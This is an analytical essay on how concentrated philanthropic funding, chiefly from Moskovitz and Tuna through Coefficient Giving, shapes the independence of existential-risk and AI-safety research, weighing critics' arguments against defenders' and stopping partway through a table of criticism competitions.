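# Donor Dependence and Intellectual Independence in Existential-Risk Research

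## Who pays for existential-risk research and who decides

Existential-risk research is the study of events that could cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's prospects. Most of it concerns artificial intelligence, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Philosophers, computer scientists, biologists and policy analysts do this work at a few university centres and a larger number of independent non-profits. Their questions range from the abstract, such as how bad extinction would be and for whom, to the practical, such as which orders for synthetic DNA a supplier should refuse.

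Wealthy donors have paid for much of existential-risk research from the start. The largest by a wide margin are Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. They make most of their donations on the advice of Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Many of the field's donors and researchers come from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping that do the most good. People inside and outside the field have long argued over whether relying on a few donors distorts the research. The answer depends a good deal on who picks the grants, what conditions come with them, and how few funders there are.

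### From the donor to the researcher

Moskovitz and Tuna hold their charitable money in a foundation called Good Ventures. As of 2025 Good Ventures had no full-time staff and relied on Open Philanthropy and the charity evaluator GiveWell to read proposals and recommend grants.

Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes five stages. An investigator, usually the programme officer for one field, identifies a possible grantee, talks to them and writes a short note for senior staff. If senior staff agree, the investigator spends one to three months on the case, which takes about 20 hours of the applicant's time. The investigator's manager and senior leadership then receive a longer write-up and normally decide within a week or two. Coefficient recommends the grant to whichever body holds the money, such as Good Ventures or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, and that body does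 its legal checks. Payment and follow-up come last.

The body that holds the money formally has the final say, but over 99.5% of the grants that leadership has conditionally approved have gone through, and in most of the exceptions the grantee asked to cancel or postpone. The choice is effectively made earlier, and partly before any paperwork, because Coefficient's staff find most grantees themselves. Outside its occasional open calls, a researcher whom no investigator has heard of has little chance of being considered.

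The donors used to be more closely involved in grant decisions. When Open Philanthropy was still a project called GiveWell Labs, by its own account, its staff and Good Ventures assessed grants jointly and Good Ventures made the final decision. If they disagreed, the staff could take the idea to another donor. By 2017, Tuna and Holden Karnofsky, the organisation's co-founder, signed off on grants. In *Projects, People and Processes*, Karnofsky (2017) explained that they meant to delegate by finding officers who would choose as the two of them would if they had more time and knew the field better. Under their "50/40/10" rule, they wanted to understand and feel excited by at least half of an officer's grants. For another 40%, they only had to be able to imagine being persuaded with more context. They would defer entirely on the last 10%, provided the grants carried no serious risk of harm.

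Under this system, an officer has wide latitude over individual grants but is hired partly for thinking like the people who approve them. Karnofsky partly recognised the danger, writing that hiring only people who fully shared Open Philanthropy's outlook would shrink the pool too far, and that trusting individuals allows decisions based on relationships instead of merit. He still preferred this system to panels like those at the US National Institutes of Health, where reviewers score proposals against fixed criteria. He thought panels are slow, teach applicants to write for the scoring system, and leave little room for unusual ideas. In *Our Grantmaking So Far*, Toner similarly argued for having as few decision-makers as possible, since it is hard to make a grant on deep or specialised grounds when many people must understand it.

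Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) reports that a typical grant now needs active sign-off from one person besides the investigator, fewer than before. Twelve days after the first conversation about an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety, staff approved an initial $10 million for it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn gives, instead uses a computer to combine several evaluators' judgements.

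### What each kind of grant controls

Core support, also called general or unrestricted support, pays for an organisation as a whole and lets its director decide what to do. A project grant pays for a stated piece of work. A fellowship pays a person, often for a year or two, and usually an intermediary organisation rather than the donor chooses the fellow.

The Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom ran at Oxford from 2005 to 2024, relied on all of these at one time or another. Sandberg (2024), one of its longest-serving researchers, recalls in his history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that in the early years staff sometimes took up less relevant topics "just to pay the bills". For a European Union project on human enhancement, they wrote the required papers while trying to protect some time for the questions they cared about. The reinsurer Amlin gave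 £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016 for work on whether insurers' shared catastrophe models could make the whole industry fail at once. Sandberg calls that work useful but "not a natural fit". Large unrestricted grants from Open Philanthropy then allowed the institute to expand in the directions its members thought best.

That is testimony from a grateful recipient, and Sandberg says the history is personal and partial. Sandberg also describes the funder as "aligned with FHI's mission", which complicates the account, because staff at an institute that already shares its donor's goals will feel free whatever the terms are.

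The weak point of core support is renewal. Coefficient does not ask most grantees for formal reports. Its investigator checks in about every six months, and Coefficient investigates again as the grant nears its end. An institute with several funders can withstand one bad review, but when an institute has only one, that funder's opinion matters a great deal at renewal. A sensible director will have this in mind well before then.

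Donors who fund specific projects exert their influence at the start, when they decide what the money is for. In 2026 the Astralis Foundation offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China could help make AI development safe. Its call for proposals, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, specifies which projects the foundation wants and which it will not fund. Applicants are free to conclude that middle powers can do very little, but they cannot use the money to study something else.

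Donor influence is harder to assess in fellowships, because it can spread through ideas without anyone giving instructions. *Why we're launching the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship* presents the programme's reasoning as a synthesis of recent thinking, particularly by Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team. The team may simply have the best arguments. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, one of the leaders of Coefficient's work on these risks, published research on extinction rates at the Oxford institute before becoming a grantmaker. When grantmakers are also among a field's leading thinkers, nobody can cleanly separate the influence of their funding from that of their reasoning.

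Researchers' employers can constrain them too. Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant to the Oxford institute was the largest in the Faculty of Philosophy's history, but much of it went unspent because the faculty limited and then froze hiring. Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, reports that the institute asked Open Philanthropy to press the university's vice-chancellor for more autonomy and that, by the staff's account, Oxford took this badly. The article also records complaints that the institute was needlessly uncooperative, and the magazine that published it receives money from Open Philanthropy. Still, in this case the donor was pushing for the researchers' freedom against the university's resistance.

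### Question, conclusion, publication

Researchers are intellectually independent if they can choose their questions, reach whatever conclusions the evidence supports, and publish them, all without losing their livelihood. A donor can interfere with any one of these freedoms without affecting the others.

The Astralis call sets only the research question. A company that lets its scientists study what they like, but has lawyers read every paper before release, restricts publication while leaving the scientists free to choose their questions and reach their own conclusions. Funding puts pressure on conclusions only if the donor cares about the answer, the researcher knows or guesses which answer the donor prefers, and the next grant seems to depend on giving it. A donor who pays for research on whether AI could cause extinction, and who sincerely wants to know, has greatly influenced the field's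 questions but may not have influenced its answers at all.

Anyone can read a grants database and see which topics got money, but a paper that someone decided not to write leaves no record. Evidence that donors influence topics will therefore always look stronger than evidence that they influence conclusions, regardless of which influence is greater.

### How the money grew

The Oxford institute's first money came from James Martin, an information-technology entrepreneur who had turned to writing about the future. In 2005 he gave the university more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history, and a small part of it paid for a few of Bostrom's researchers for three years. According to Sandberg, academic funders prefer work with prestige, a track record and a disciplinary home, and the institute had none of these. Cambridge followed in 2012 with the Centre for the Study of Existential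 Risk. The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future* records that Tallinn, one of the centre's three founders, donated the money to set it up.

Funding stayed small until about 2015, when Elon Musk paid for a first round of AI-safety grants and Open Philanthropy began to move from choosing its causes to making grants. Open Philanthropy gave the Oxford institute £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 sum was more than ten times what James Martin's school had provided between 2006 and 2012.

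For nine months in 2022, the FTX Future Fund, backed by the cryptocurrency trader Sam Bankman-Fried, looked like a second funder on the scale of Open Philanthropy, until his exchange went bankrupt that November. At about the same time, Open Philanthropy raised its bar for grants and warned that it would discontinue more funding than usual.

Funding then recovered, mostly from the same source. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and field-building (paying for the positions, training and meetings that turn a topic into an established area of research), and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. When it changed its name, it also turned its focus areas into funds that other donors can support separately, though it said Good Ventures planned to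 keep increasing its own giving. TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) puts Coefficient's total for all causes since 2014 at about $7 billion, overwhelmingly from Moskovitz and Tuna.

### How concentrated the funding is

Critics have made the concentration of funding a political issue. Fortune (2025) reported the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who traces more than $1 billion of spending on AI risk to a handful of donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The concentration itself is not much disputed, and it can be quantified using a bulletin for AI safety grant-seekers that is current to August 2026.

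| Grantmaker | Where the money comes from | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | $400M | $1,000M |
| Longview Philanthropy | Large donors whom it advises | $60M | $350M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn | $35M | $30M |
| Macroscopic Ventures | A Swiss non-profit that also invests | $30M | $100M |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M |
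| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors | $10M | no figure |
| Manifund | Donors to an open funding platform | $6M | $6M |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Public donations | $3M | no figure |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | 0 | $250M |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | 0 | $20M |
| BlueDot Impact | Donors, Coefficient among them | 0 | $4M |
| **Total** | | **$554M** | **$1,780M** |

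Coefficient's share of the 2025 total is 400/554, or about 72%. For 2026 it is 1,000/1,780, about 56%.

The largest share doesn't show how the rest of the money is spread, so it helps to calculate the effective number of funders too. This is one divided by the sum of the squares of the funders' shares, with each share written as a fraction. Four equal funders give 1 / (4 × 0.25²) = 4, and the number falls as the shares become more unequal. (Economists use the same sum of squares, the Herfindahl index, to measure concentration in markets.) For 2025, Coefficient alone contributes 0.72², or about 0.52, and all the others together add about 0.02. The effective number is therefore 1 / 0.54, or about 1.8, which means that although eight organisations gave money, the field was about as concentrated as if it had had slightly fewer than two equal funders. For 2026, the squares add up to 0.38 and the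 effective number is about 2.6.

Reliance on a few funders is not new in existential-risk research. Between 2005 and 2016, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute got 60% of its money from the Oxford Martin School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors. That gives an effective number of funders between 2.3 and 2.5, depending on whether the private donors are counted as one funder or as many small ones.

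The 2025 share is fairly robust to different estimates of Coefficient's spending. The $400 million comes from public grants in two of Coefficient's funds, and nobody outside Coefficient knows how much unpublished AI work there was. Using Coefficient's own figure of $351 million, which covers a slightly different set of activities, would lower the share to 70%. *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), a hostile article in Jacobin, counts nearly $490 million for "long-term and existential risk" out of roughly $840 million in Coefficient grants for 2025. That includes some biosecurity, but even if all of it had gone to AI, the share would be 76%.

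Some funding may be counted twice because Coefficient funds BlueDot, the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund, and Lightcone Commons draws on money from Moskovitz and Tallinn. Excluding BlueDot, Manifund and Lightcone Commons entirely changes Coefficient's 2026 share by only one percentage point.

The 2026 figures are much less certain. Longview's $350 million is a projection that doubles its growth over the first half of the year, and the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an estimate from its early announcements. If both turn out half as large, Coefficient's share is 68% and the effective number is 2.1, which would reverse most of the change since 2025. The apparent spread of funding across more donors therefore depends largely on two guesses. Coefficient's own $1 billion is also hard to reconcile with its other totals. TNW reports that Coefficient expected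 to give away $2 billion in 2026, with about half going to global health charities, which leaves too little for $1 billion of AI grants and everything else. The $1 billion probably includes the full value of multi-year commitments.

The table does not include government or company money. The British government's AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, whose backers include Anthropic and Amazon. The institute says the project's funding has reached £27 million. Adding all of that to the 2025 total would lower Coefficient's share to about 68%. Including what AI companies spend on their own safety teams could lower it much further, but researchers who want to work outside those companies cannot apply for that money.

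Counting funders may also overstate how diverse the field's funding is. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that much of Moskovitz's and Tallinn's wealth depends on AI. If so, a downturn in AI could reduce funding from several of the sources in the table at once.

### Biosecurity and nuclear risk

Who pays for pandemic work depends entirely on how broadly one defines the field. A rough estimate from about 2024, prepared under contract for Open Philanthropy, put philanthropic spending on biosecurity at around $1 billion a year. The Wellcome Trust gave about $370 million of that, the Gates Foundation $330 million, the vaccine coalition CEPI $180 million and the Novo Nordisk Foundation $110 million. On these figures, the effective number of funders is between three and four, and Open Philanthropy ranks somewhere between fourth and eighth.

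Existential-risk researchers, however, mostly work on a narrow part of biosecurity, pandemics that could threaten civilisation, and especially engineered ones. This work received about 4% of the total, and the author thought, with low confidence, that effective-altruist funders, chiefly Open Philanthropy, supplied more than 80% of that. A specialist in engineered pandemics therefore had more or less one large funder to approach, while a specialist in vaccines for known diseases had several. Coefficient has since raised its biosecurity giving from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026, so the effective-altruist share of funding for this narrower work will have risen unless other funders' giving has grown as fast.

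Comparable figures for nuclear risk are hard to compile, partly because governments fund so much of the expertise, but the field's dependence on private donors is clear. The MacArthur Foundation, for years the largest private funder of nuclear-security work, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field, and no donor of the same size was ready to replace it.

### One decision

In July 2026 Resolution, a new non-profit led by Geoffrey Irving, announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Resolution works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million, which includes a small budget for grants to others, and another $52 million that depends on hiring and on how much computing power the work needs. Coefficient is the only initial funder, though Resolution hopes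 to raise money from a mix of sources once it has results. Six weeks passed between the first conversation and the confirmed grant.

Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, called its $160 million commitment to Resolution "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). The grant is larger than the $154 million that all the other funders in the table together gave to AI safety in all of 2025. It is also more than four times the size of the Alignment Project, which divided its money among 60 grantees in its first round. The grant is not typical, and more than two people may well have had to approve it. But no other grantmaker in the table gave away enough in 2025 to have made a grant this large, though two are projected to do so in 2026.

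## The case that concentrated funding compromises the field

Some critics of this concentration work in the field and think donors have made it too narrow. Others, many of whom oppose AI regulation, think donors have made the field far larger than the danger warrants. The two groups want opposite changes to the funding, but their arguments are mostly the same.

### The critics inside the field

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk argued that a single worldview had dominated their field since its founding. They called it the techno-utopian approach and said it combined three views. Transhumanists see value in people becoming, or giving way to, beings with longer and richer lives. Total utilitarians want as much well-being as possible in the universe, no matter who has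 it. Strong longtermists hold that, at least in some situations, people ought to choose whatever is best for the very long run.

Together these make the loss of a vast technological future the worst thing that could happen. Cremer and Kemp read Bostrom's original definition as implying that a billion years of fair and sustainable human life without much new technology would be an existential catastrophe, just as extinction in a nuclear war would be. They doubted that many people alive would agree, and argued that because nobody knows which moral theory is right, it is risky for a field to rely on only one, especially an unusual one.

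Most of the paper is about ideas, but a long note lists the field's funders, including Musk, Buterin and Tallinn. By December 2021 Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on risks from AI (not all of them existential), $99 million for biosecurity and $37 million for other global catastrophic risks. Donors often had advisory roles too. Musk, for instance, sat on the advisory board of the Cambridge centre where Kemp worked. The paper also says that the techno-utopian view "appears to resonate with key funders", and cites a series of essays by Karnofsky as an example.

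"Resonate" is a cautious word, and rightly so. Cremer and Kemp showed that the main funder and the most-read authors thought alike, without showing how that came about. Their own history makes it unlikely that donors invented the ideas, since they trace them to papers Bostrom published in 2002 and 2003, long before Open Philanthropy existed. What donors could have done is decide that these ideas, and not some rival set, would get institutes and salaries. Cremer and Kemp did find the rivals in poor shape. Two of Bostrom's central papers had 1,046 citations between them, against 24 for a 2018 paper that proposed a different framework. (They called the comparison imperfect. It is, if only because Bostrom's papers had many more years to collect citations.)

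Cremer and Kemp thought this narrowness had practical drawbacks. Researchers looked for single hazards that could kill everyone and neglected how climate change, wars and fragile infrastructure might combine. They also rarely asked how to stop a dangerous technology. Cremer and Kemp noticed that the same scholars were much readier to restrict risky biology experiments than to restrict AI, and suggested this was because the techno-utopian future depends on advanced AI but not on the experiments.

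"Democratising Risk", by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, called for citizens' assemblies to judge the field's policy recommendations and for researchers from more disciplines, countries and moral traditions. It drew on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed that a varied group of problem-solvers can beat a uniform group of individually better ones. Their result depends on strong conditions, including that whenever the group is stuck on a wrong answer, someone in the pool can see a better one. It is hard to say whether that is true of research on human extinction.

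When the paper came out, Cremer separately published a longer list of reforms, along with an account of pressure not to publish. Several of the reforms concerned money. She wanted effective altruism to break up its large funding bodies, make each organisation less dependent on the movement's donors and on technology billionaires, fund critical work, make its funding decisions transparent and give the community bottom-up control over grants. She also asked for protection for whistle-blowers and an end to the habit of classifying everything as too dangerous to discuss.

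Some of these proposals conflict. If Cremer is right that the community is unrepresentative, letting it control the grants would put people who mostly share the donors' outlook in charge. Breaking up a funder has a similar weakness. If five bodies all spent Moskovitz and Tuna's money, more people would make decisions, but an institute that lost the couple's confidence might still have no other source of funding.

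### Who has the right to decide

Political philosophers such as Rob Reich and Emma Saunders-Hastings object to foundation power for reasons that would hold even if every grant were excellent. A large foundation turns private wealth into influence over public matters. Tax law subsidises it, voters cannot remove its directors, and it has no customers who could go elsewhere. Reich is particularly concerned with this lack of accountability. Saunders-Hastings stresses the relationship between donors and other citizens. She argues that donors who settle questions that citizens ought to settle together put themselves above their fellow citizens, however generous they are.

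The objection seems to apply especially strongly to existential risk, because the subject is everyone's survival. Cremer and Kemp made a similar point when they called avoiding extinction a communal project. But Reich also defends foundations on the grounds that they can pay for long, uncertain experiments that neither governments nor companies would fund, and whose results the public can later adopt or reject. Research on human extinction fitted that description very well in 2005.

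Neither philosopher's argument requires the research to be biased, because a donor could set a good agenda without having the right to set it. The critics' other arguments are about whether the research can be trusted.

### The critics outside

In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed American distrust of AI on what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". According to *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), Sacks claimed that Open Philanthropy had paid for a global publicity campaign about godlike AI. As evidence he cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought the benefits of AI outweighed its harms.

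The poll doesn't support that conclusion, because China and the United States also differ in their press, politics and recent economic growth, and a single comparison between them cannot isolate the effect of one foundation's grants. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, made a better point in reply. Most people's worries about AI were about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which these donors don't pay researchers to study. This suggests that the donors' money did not create most of the public's fear.

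That reply is weaker now than it was in 2025. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, posted a resignation message that set off an online panic about extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes millions of people discovering that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of catastrophe. If they were only learning this then, years of supposed propaganda had not reached them.

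Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose research Sacks relied on, has done much more to document the charge. She calls the network of AI-risk organisations "top down" rather than grassroots. In October 2026 she published a map of its funding, totalling $2.879 billion, about 71% of it from Coefficient Giving. This percentage measures something different from Coefficient's 72% share of AI-safety grants in 2025, though the two are close. Weiss-Blatt's total combines grants already made, projections, and transfers between organisations, which can count the same dollar twice.

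The largest projection is Coefficient Giving's $1 billion forecast for 2026. Coefficient's 71% share of the $2.879 billion total is about $2.04 billion, so the forecast could account for nearly half of it. Subtracting $1 billion from both figures would lower Coefficient's share to about 56%, but that overcorrects, because Coefficient had already committed a good deal of the money by October. Coefficient is the largest source either way, but the map doesn't reliably show how much anyone has spent.

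*The $43 Billion Machine*, a report by the Bull Moose Project, a campaign group, extends the charge to state AI laws and to fellowships that place people in Senate offices and federal agencies. Its total is looser still. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a New York Post summary that gives the figures as $5.9 billion spent and $37.8 billion pledged, so about six-sevenths of the total is pledges. In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first group of Horizon fellows, who work on Capitol Hill and at think tanks. This shows who paid for the posts, but not that the fellows promote the donor's views.

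Weiss-Blatt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, published in Techdirt, argues that effective altruism's founders cared about AI risk from the beginning and used global poverty to draw people in. Her evidence is mostly what members wrote to each other. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, valued the movement's other causes only as a way to bring people to "the actual plot". Others advised keeping quiet about extinction in public. She also cites the Centre for Effective Altruism's "funnel", which narrowed from a broad audience to a small core. Moving a few people all the way through it mattered more than moving everyone one step.

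These quotations show that some prominent members wanted a public image that differed from their private priorities. They are weaker evidence of a plan that everyone shared, and the poverty work was real, since about half of what Coefficient expected to give in 2026 was for global health charities. Weiss-Blatt's timeline also weakens the charge that donors manufactured the alarm. Her best quotations date from 2011 to 2015, and she dates Open Philanthropy's decision to make AI a priority to 2016, so by her own account people believed in the risk before most of the money arrived.

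Kevin Bass, who posts about AI politics on X, alleges that a "self-amplifying feedback loop" keeps alarm about AI growing (Bass 2026). He says Moskovitz's foundation holds shares in Anthropic, so the company's growth provides more money for groups that warn about AI and for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Bass concludes that METR is on Anthropic's payroll. Even if his facts are right, that doesn't follow, because the foundation is separate from the company whose shares it owns. But an evaluator has a conflict of interest worth knowing about if its funder gets richer when the company it evaluates does well.

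### The argument they share

With the rhetoric removed, the insiders and the outsiders are both relying on something like this:

1. A few donors supply most of the field's money.
2. Those donors have a definite view of which risks matter and why.
3. Researchers who depend on the money either adapt to that view or lose out to people who already hold it.
4. So when researchers in the field agree with each other, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

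A standard formula shows how much correlated errors weaken a group's estimate. Suppose *n* people estimate some quantity equally reliably, and the correlation between any two people's errors is *ρ*. Their average is then only as reliable as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent people. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in the field gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose control of its future before 2100. That estimate counts as 59 independent opinions if their errors are independent, about nine if *ρ* is 0.1, and about three if *ρ* is 0.3.

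Nobody has measured *ρ* for this group, and funding is only one thing that could raise it. People who read the same papers and go to the same conferences will make similar mistakes whoever pays them.

The argument also leaves open whether the field is right. Adelstein correctly told Fortune that wealthy people's agreement about a risk "isn't an argument against it". The critics' better claim is that agreement among the donors' grantees is weaker evidence than their number suggests, and that outsiders should examine the grantees' reasons instead. In most sciences, failed predictions eventually expose a mistaken consensus. Campos and Schiff, who have studied philanthropic funding for work on extreme AI risks, list a lack of feedback loops among the problems with that funding, so errors in this field may last longer.

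### What would test it

Grant totals support the claim that the field depends on a few donors in AI safety and in work on engineered pandemics. The collapse of FTX offers evidence of how much harm such dependence does when a donor disappears. Newer money from AI company shares will test whether having more donors makes the field more independent. TNW is sceptical, noting that founders' shares, employees' shares and corporate budgets all lead back to "the same handful of companies".

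Hardly anyone denies that the donors have their own views on existential risk, and Karnofsky published his at length. Some donors may also have a financial stake in what the research concludes, because they hold shares in AI companies.

The case depends almost entirely on whether researchers adapt to the donors' view or lose out to those who already hold it, and this is the question on which evidence is hardest to get. If researchers adapt, they should change subjects when funding priorities change. Filippa Lentzos has complained of this in biosecurity, and global health offers an older case with better records. If dissenters lose out instead, the effect is harder to see because nobody has to change their mind. The relevant evidence is who was hired and trained, above all in academic fields that foundations built almost from nothing. Cases of critics losing grants or jobs show whether researchers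 have good reason to be afraid, which is a separate question. A field could be very uniform even if no critic had ever lost a grant or job, because its donor had never funded anyone likely to disagree.

The natural way to check whether the field's agreement is weak evidence is to ask people who know the subject but have never taken its donors' money. If they give similar answers, the donors probably haven't distorted the field's views much. This check is hard to do well because many of the best-informed outsiders work for AI companies and have interests of their own.

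### Too narrow or too large

If Cremer and Kemp are right, a field with many different funders would contain more kinds of work, including more on climate and social vulnerability, more ethics that isn't utilitarian, and more attention to halting technologies. If Sacks and Weiss-Blatt are right, there would be far fewer researchers and much less alarm without these donors. A field could be both too large and too narrow, with many people doing roughly the same thing, but the remedies conflict. Dividing Coefficient's AI budget among ten boards with different outlooks would address much of Cremer's complaint but none of Sacks's, because the total would stay the same. Cutting the budget by nine-tenths might satisfy Sacks, but would probably make the field narrower, since funders who are short of money tend to keep funding the work they already know.

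Funding from beyond the current donors should help show whether they alone sustain the field. If they do, governments should have little interest in paying for the same research, yet the British government now leads a fund for AI alignment. Weiss-Blatt counts Britain's AI policy under Rishi Sunak among the movement's lobbying successes, which could explain the government's interest. She may be partly right, but treating every independent endorsement as a sign of the donors' influence makes the charge very hard to disprove.

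Critics disagree about what the money buys. In 2021 Cremer and Kemp complained that the field preferred research on building advanced AI safely to delays, moratoria or democratic control. Weiss-Blatt complains that effective altruists lobby for strict licensing, limits on open-source models and criminal liability for developers. Each may have been right at the time of writing. Tallinn's stated priorities for his fund now include speed limits on AI development, veto committees and off-switches, which are close to what Cremer and Kemp had found missing. On this point, the range of funded work grew without a change of donors, which counts against the claim that concentrated money keeps a field narrow. Cremer and Kemp could reply that this work should not have depended on a billionaire's interest.

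## The case that large donors enabled the field without controlling it

Defenders of the donors argue that nobody else was likely to pay for the research. Economists call preventing extinction a public good because everyone benefits, including those who contribute nothing. A country with 4% of the world's people would get about 4% of the benefit if it paid for all the research, and much less if the benefit to future generations counts. Those generations can't vote for the research or help pay for it, and politicians get little credit for preventing disasters. Markets provide little incentive either, because insurers can't sell cover against an event that would leave nobody to make a claim.

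On this view, the field would hardly exist without private donors. No neutral body ever offered to pay for it, so the fair comparison is with no field at all rather than with a neutrally funded one.

The early history mostly supports this. The Future of Humanity Institute lived largely on private and company money for its first decade, and its European Union project pulled staff away from the questions they cared about. But governments do pay for work on some rare catastrophes. NASA has searched since 1998 for asteroids big enough to threaten civilisation. That spending is easy to defend because astronomers can count asteroids and nobody disputes the physics. Private money matters most where experts still disagree about whether the danger is real, which is also where a donor's own judgement has the most influence.

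Comparing the donor-funded field with no field at all is a good answer to someone who thinks Moskovitz and Tuna should have kept their money, but a weaker one to Cremer, who wanted more people to control the same money. To answer her, defenders need a reason to think that wider control would have produced worse grants.

### Hits-based giving

Karnofsky gave such a reason in 2016, when he set out Open Philanthropy's policy of "hits-based giving", which means backing projects that will mostly fail for the sake of a few very large successes. In his example, one $1 million grant is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths, while another has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both prevent 500 deaths on average (0.1 × 5,000), so he would count them as equally good.

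Karnofsky thought the biggest successes in philanthropy had usually looked like the second grant. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the crop research behind the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick paid for early work on the contraceptive pill when other funders would not. He acknowledged that such a list may suffer from survivorship bias, since nobody remembers the failures.

He drew the uncomfortable conclusion that a funder looking for hits should not insist on strong evidence, defer to expert opinion or avoid controversy, and should have as few people as possible making decisions. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, an updated version of the policy, keeps the point about having few decision-makers. Decisions that need compromise between many perspectives tend to be reasonable, but they filter out unusual ideas.

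Suppose five reviewers score two proposals out of ten. All five give an ordinary project a 6. One reviewer gives a strange project a 10 and the other four give it a 3, for an average of 4.4. The strange project loses on average score, and would lose a vote four to one. But if the reviewers instead estimate deaths prevented, they might all say 500 for the ordinary project, while the reviewer whoLiked the strange one says 5,000 for it and the others say zero. The strange project then wins, with an average of 1,000. So the argument works against votes and capped scores, but not against every way of combining opinions.

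It also doesn't show that one donor should hold most of the money. If each grant independently has a 10% chance of success, a donor who makes ten grants has a 35% chance of no successes, and a donor who makes thirty has a 4% chance. But thirty donors making one grant each would give the field the same 4% chance. Karnofsky himself preferred "a world of individuals pursuing ideas that they're excited about" to one in which people agree beforehand, which is at least as good an argument for having many independent funders.

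The evidence on group decisions is thin. Open Philanthropy later named the choice between consensus and "picking favorites" as an open question in science funding. Niehaus (2023), summarising the state of knowledge, noted that Azoulay and Li had discussed funding models without reaching a conclusion on this question.

Existential-risk research also has little record to judge by. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Wildeford (2016) offered $1,500 to anyone who would study that question. The successes Coefficient Giving now describes from its own grants are in protein design, housing reform and farm animal welfare. It counts its biosecurity team's work among the disappointments, because most of the pandemic-preparedness funding its grantees campaigned for after COVID-19 never came through. Judging the field by this record is partly unfair, since a prevented extinction would look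 like nothing happening. But defenders of hits-based giving are asking for trust in a method whose results in this area are hard to see.

Karnofsky expected outsiders to see even his best grants as overconfident and poorly informed, and accepted that they might sometimes be right. This makes outside criticism hard for a donor to use, because good and bad bets will both attract it. He also chose not to put very high weight on avoiding "echo chambers". He lived with friends who shared his interest in giving, and thought that barring friends from advising him or applying for grants would exclude some of the people whose opinions he valued most. His safeguards included telling decision-makers about such ties and seeking the best counter-arguments. In August 2017 Open Philanthropy stopped writing publicly about its staff's personal relationships with partner organisations, so outsiders cannot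 easily check how well telling decision-makers about these ties works.

### Every funder steers

Governments steer research too. Karnofsky thought review panels suited governments, which mainly want to avoid looking unfair or supporting poor work. Such panels favour subjects the reviewers already recognise. Universities steer research through hiring, as Oxford did when its philosophy faculty froze appointments at the Future of Humanity Institute.

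This is a good reply to anyone who wants a neutral funder, since none exists, but it doesn't answer the complaint that funding is concentrated. A chemist turned down by one agency can often try another with different priorities. In 2025, funding for AI safety work outside AI companies was so concentrated that a researcher had, in effect, fewer than two equally large funders to try.

Defenders also say that donors and researchers may agree because they find the same arguments convincing. People don't distrust an oncologist who says cancer is dangerous just because a cancer charity pays her salary. Bostrom's main ideas predate Open Philanthropy, which supports the defenders' argument. Open Philanthropy's staff say they have funded hundreds of people who reject basic premises of its work on catastrophic risks, including some who doubt that AI poses such a risk.

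If shared reasons explain the agreement, donors should be willing to hear arguments that those reasons are bad, and to change their grants if they are. Several donors have paid people to try to persuade them that their reasons are bad.

### Paying for disagreement

In December 2021, Cremer wrote about the difficulty of publishing the paper she had written with Kemp. William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded effective altruism, replied publicly that he was sorry. He had only skimmed the paper, but said he was keen to fund in-depth criticism of effective altruism and longtermism, or of the practical conclusions people drew from them. He invited anyone who wanted money for such work, or knew someone who did, to write to him, and said he would try to consider suggestions or pass them on by the end of January.

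Cremer later wrote that after a meeting she had sent concrete steps for testing decentralised funding and offered to help, but that MacAskill and his team had shown no interest in following up. The two accounts are compatible, because MacAskill had offered to pay for criticism, which is a smaller step than letting other people decide where the money goes.

Three competitions followed in the next two years:

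| Competition | Source of the money | Judges | Entries | Paid to winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
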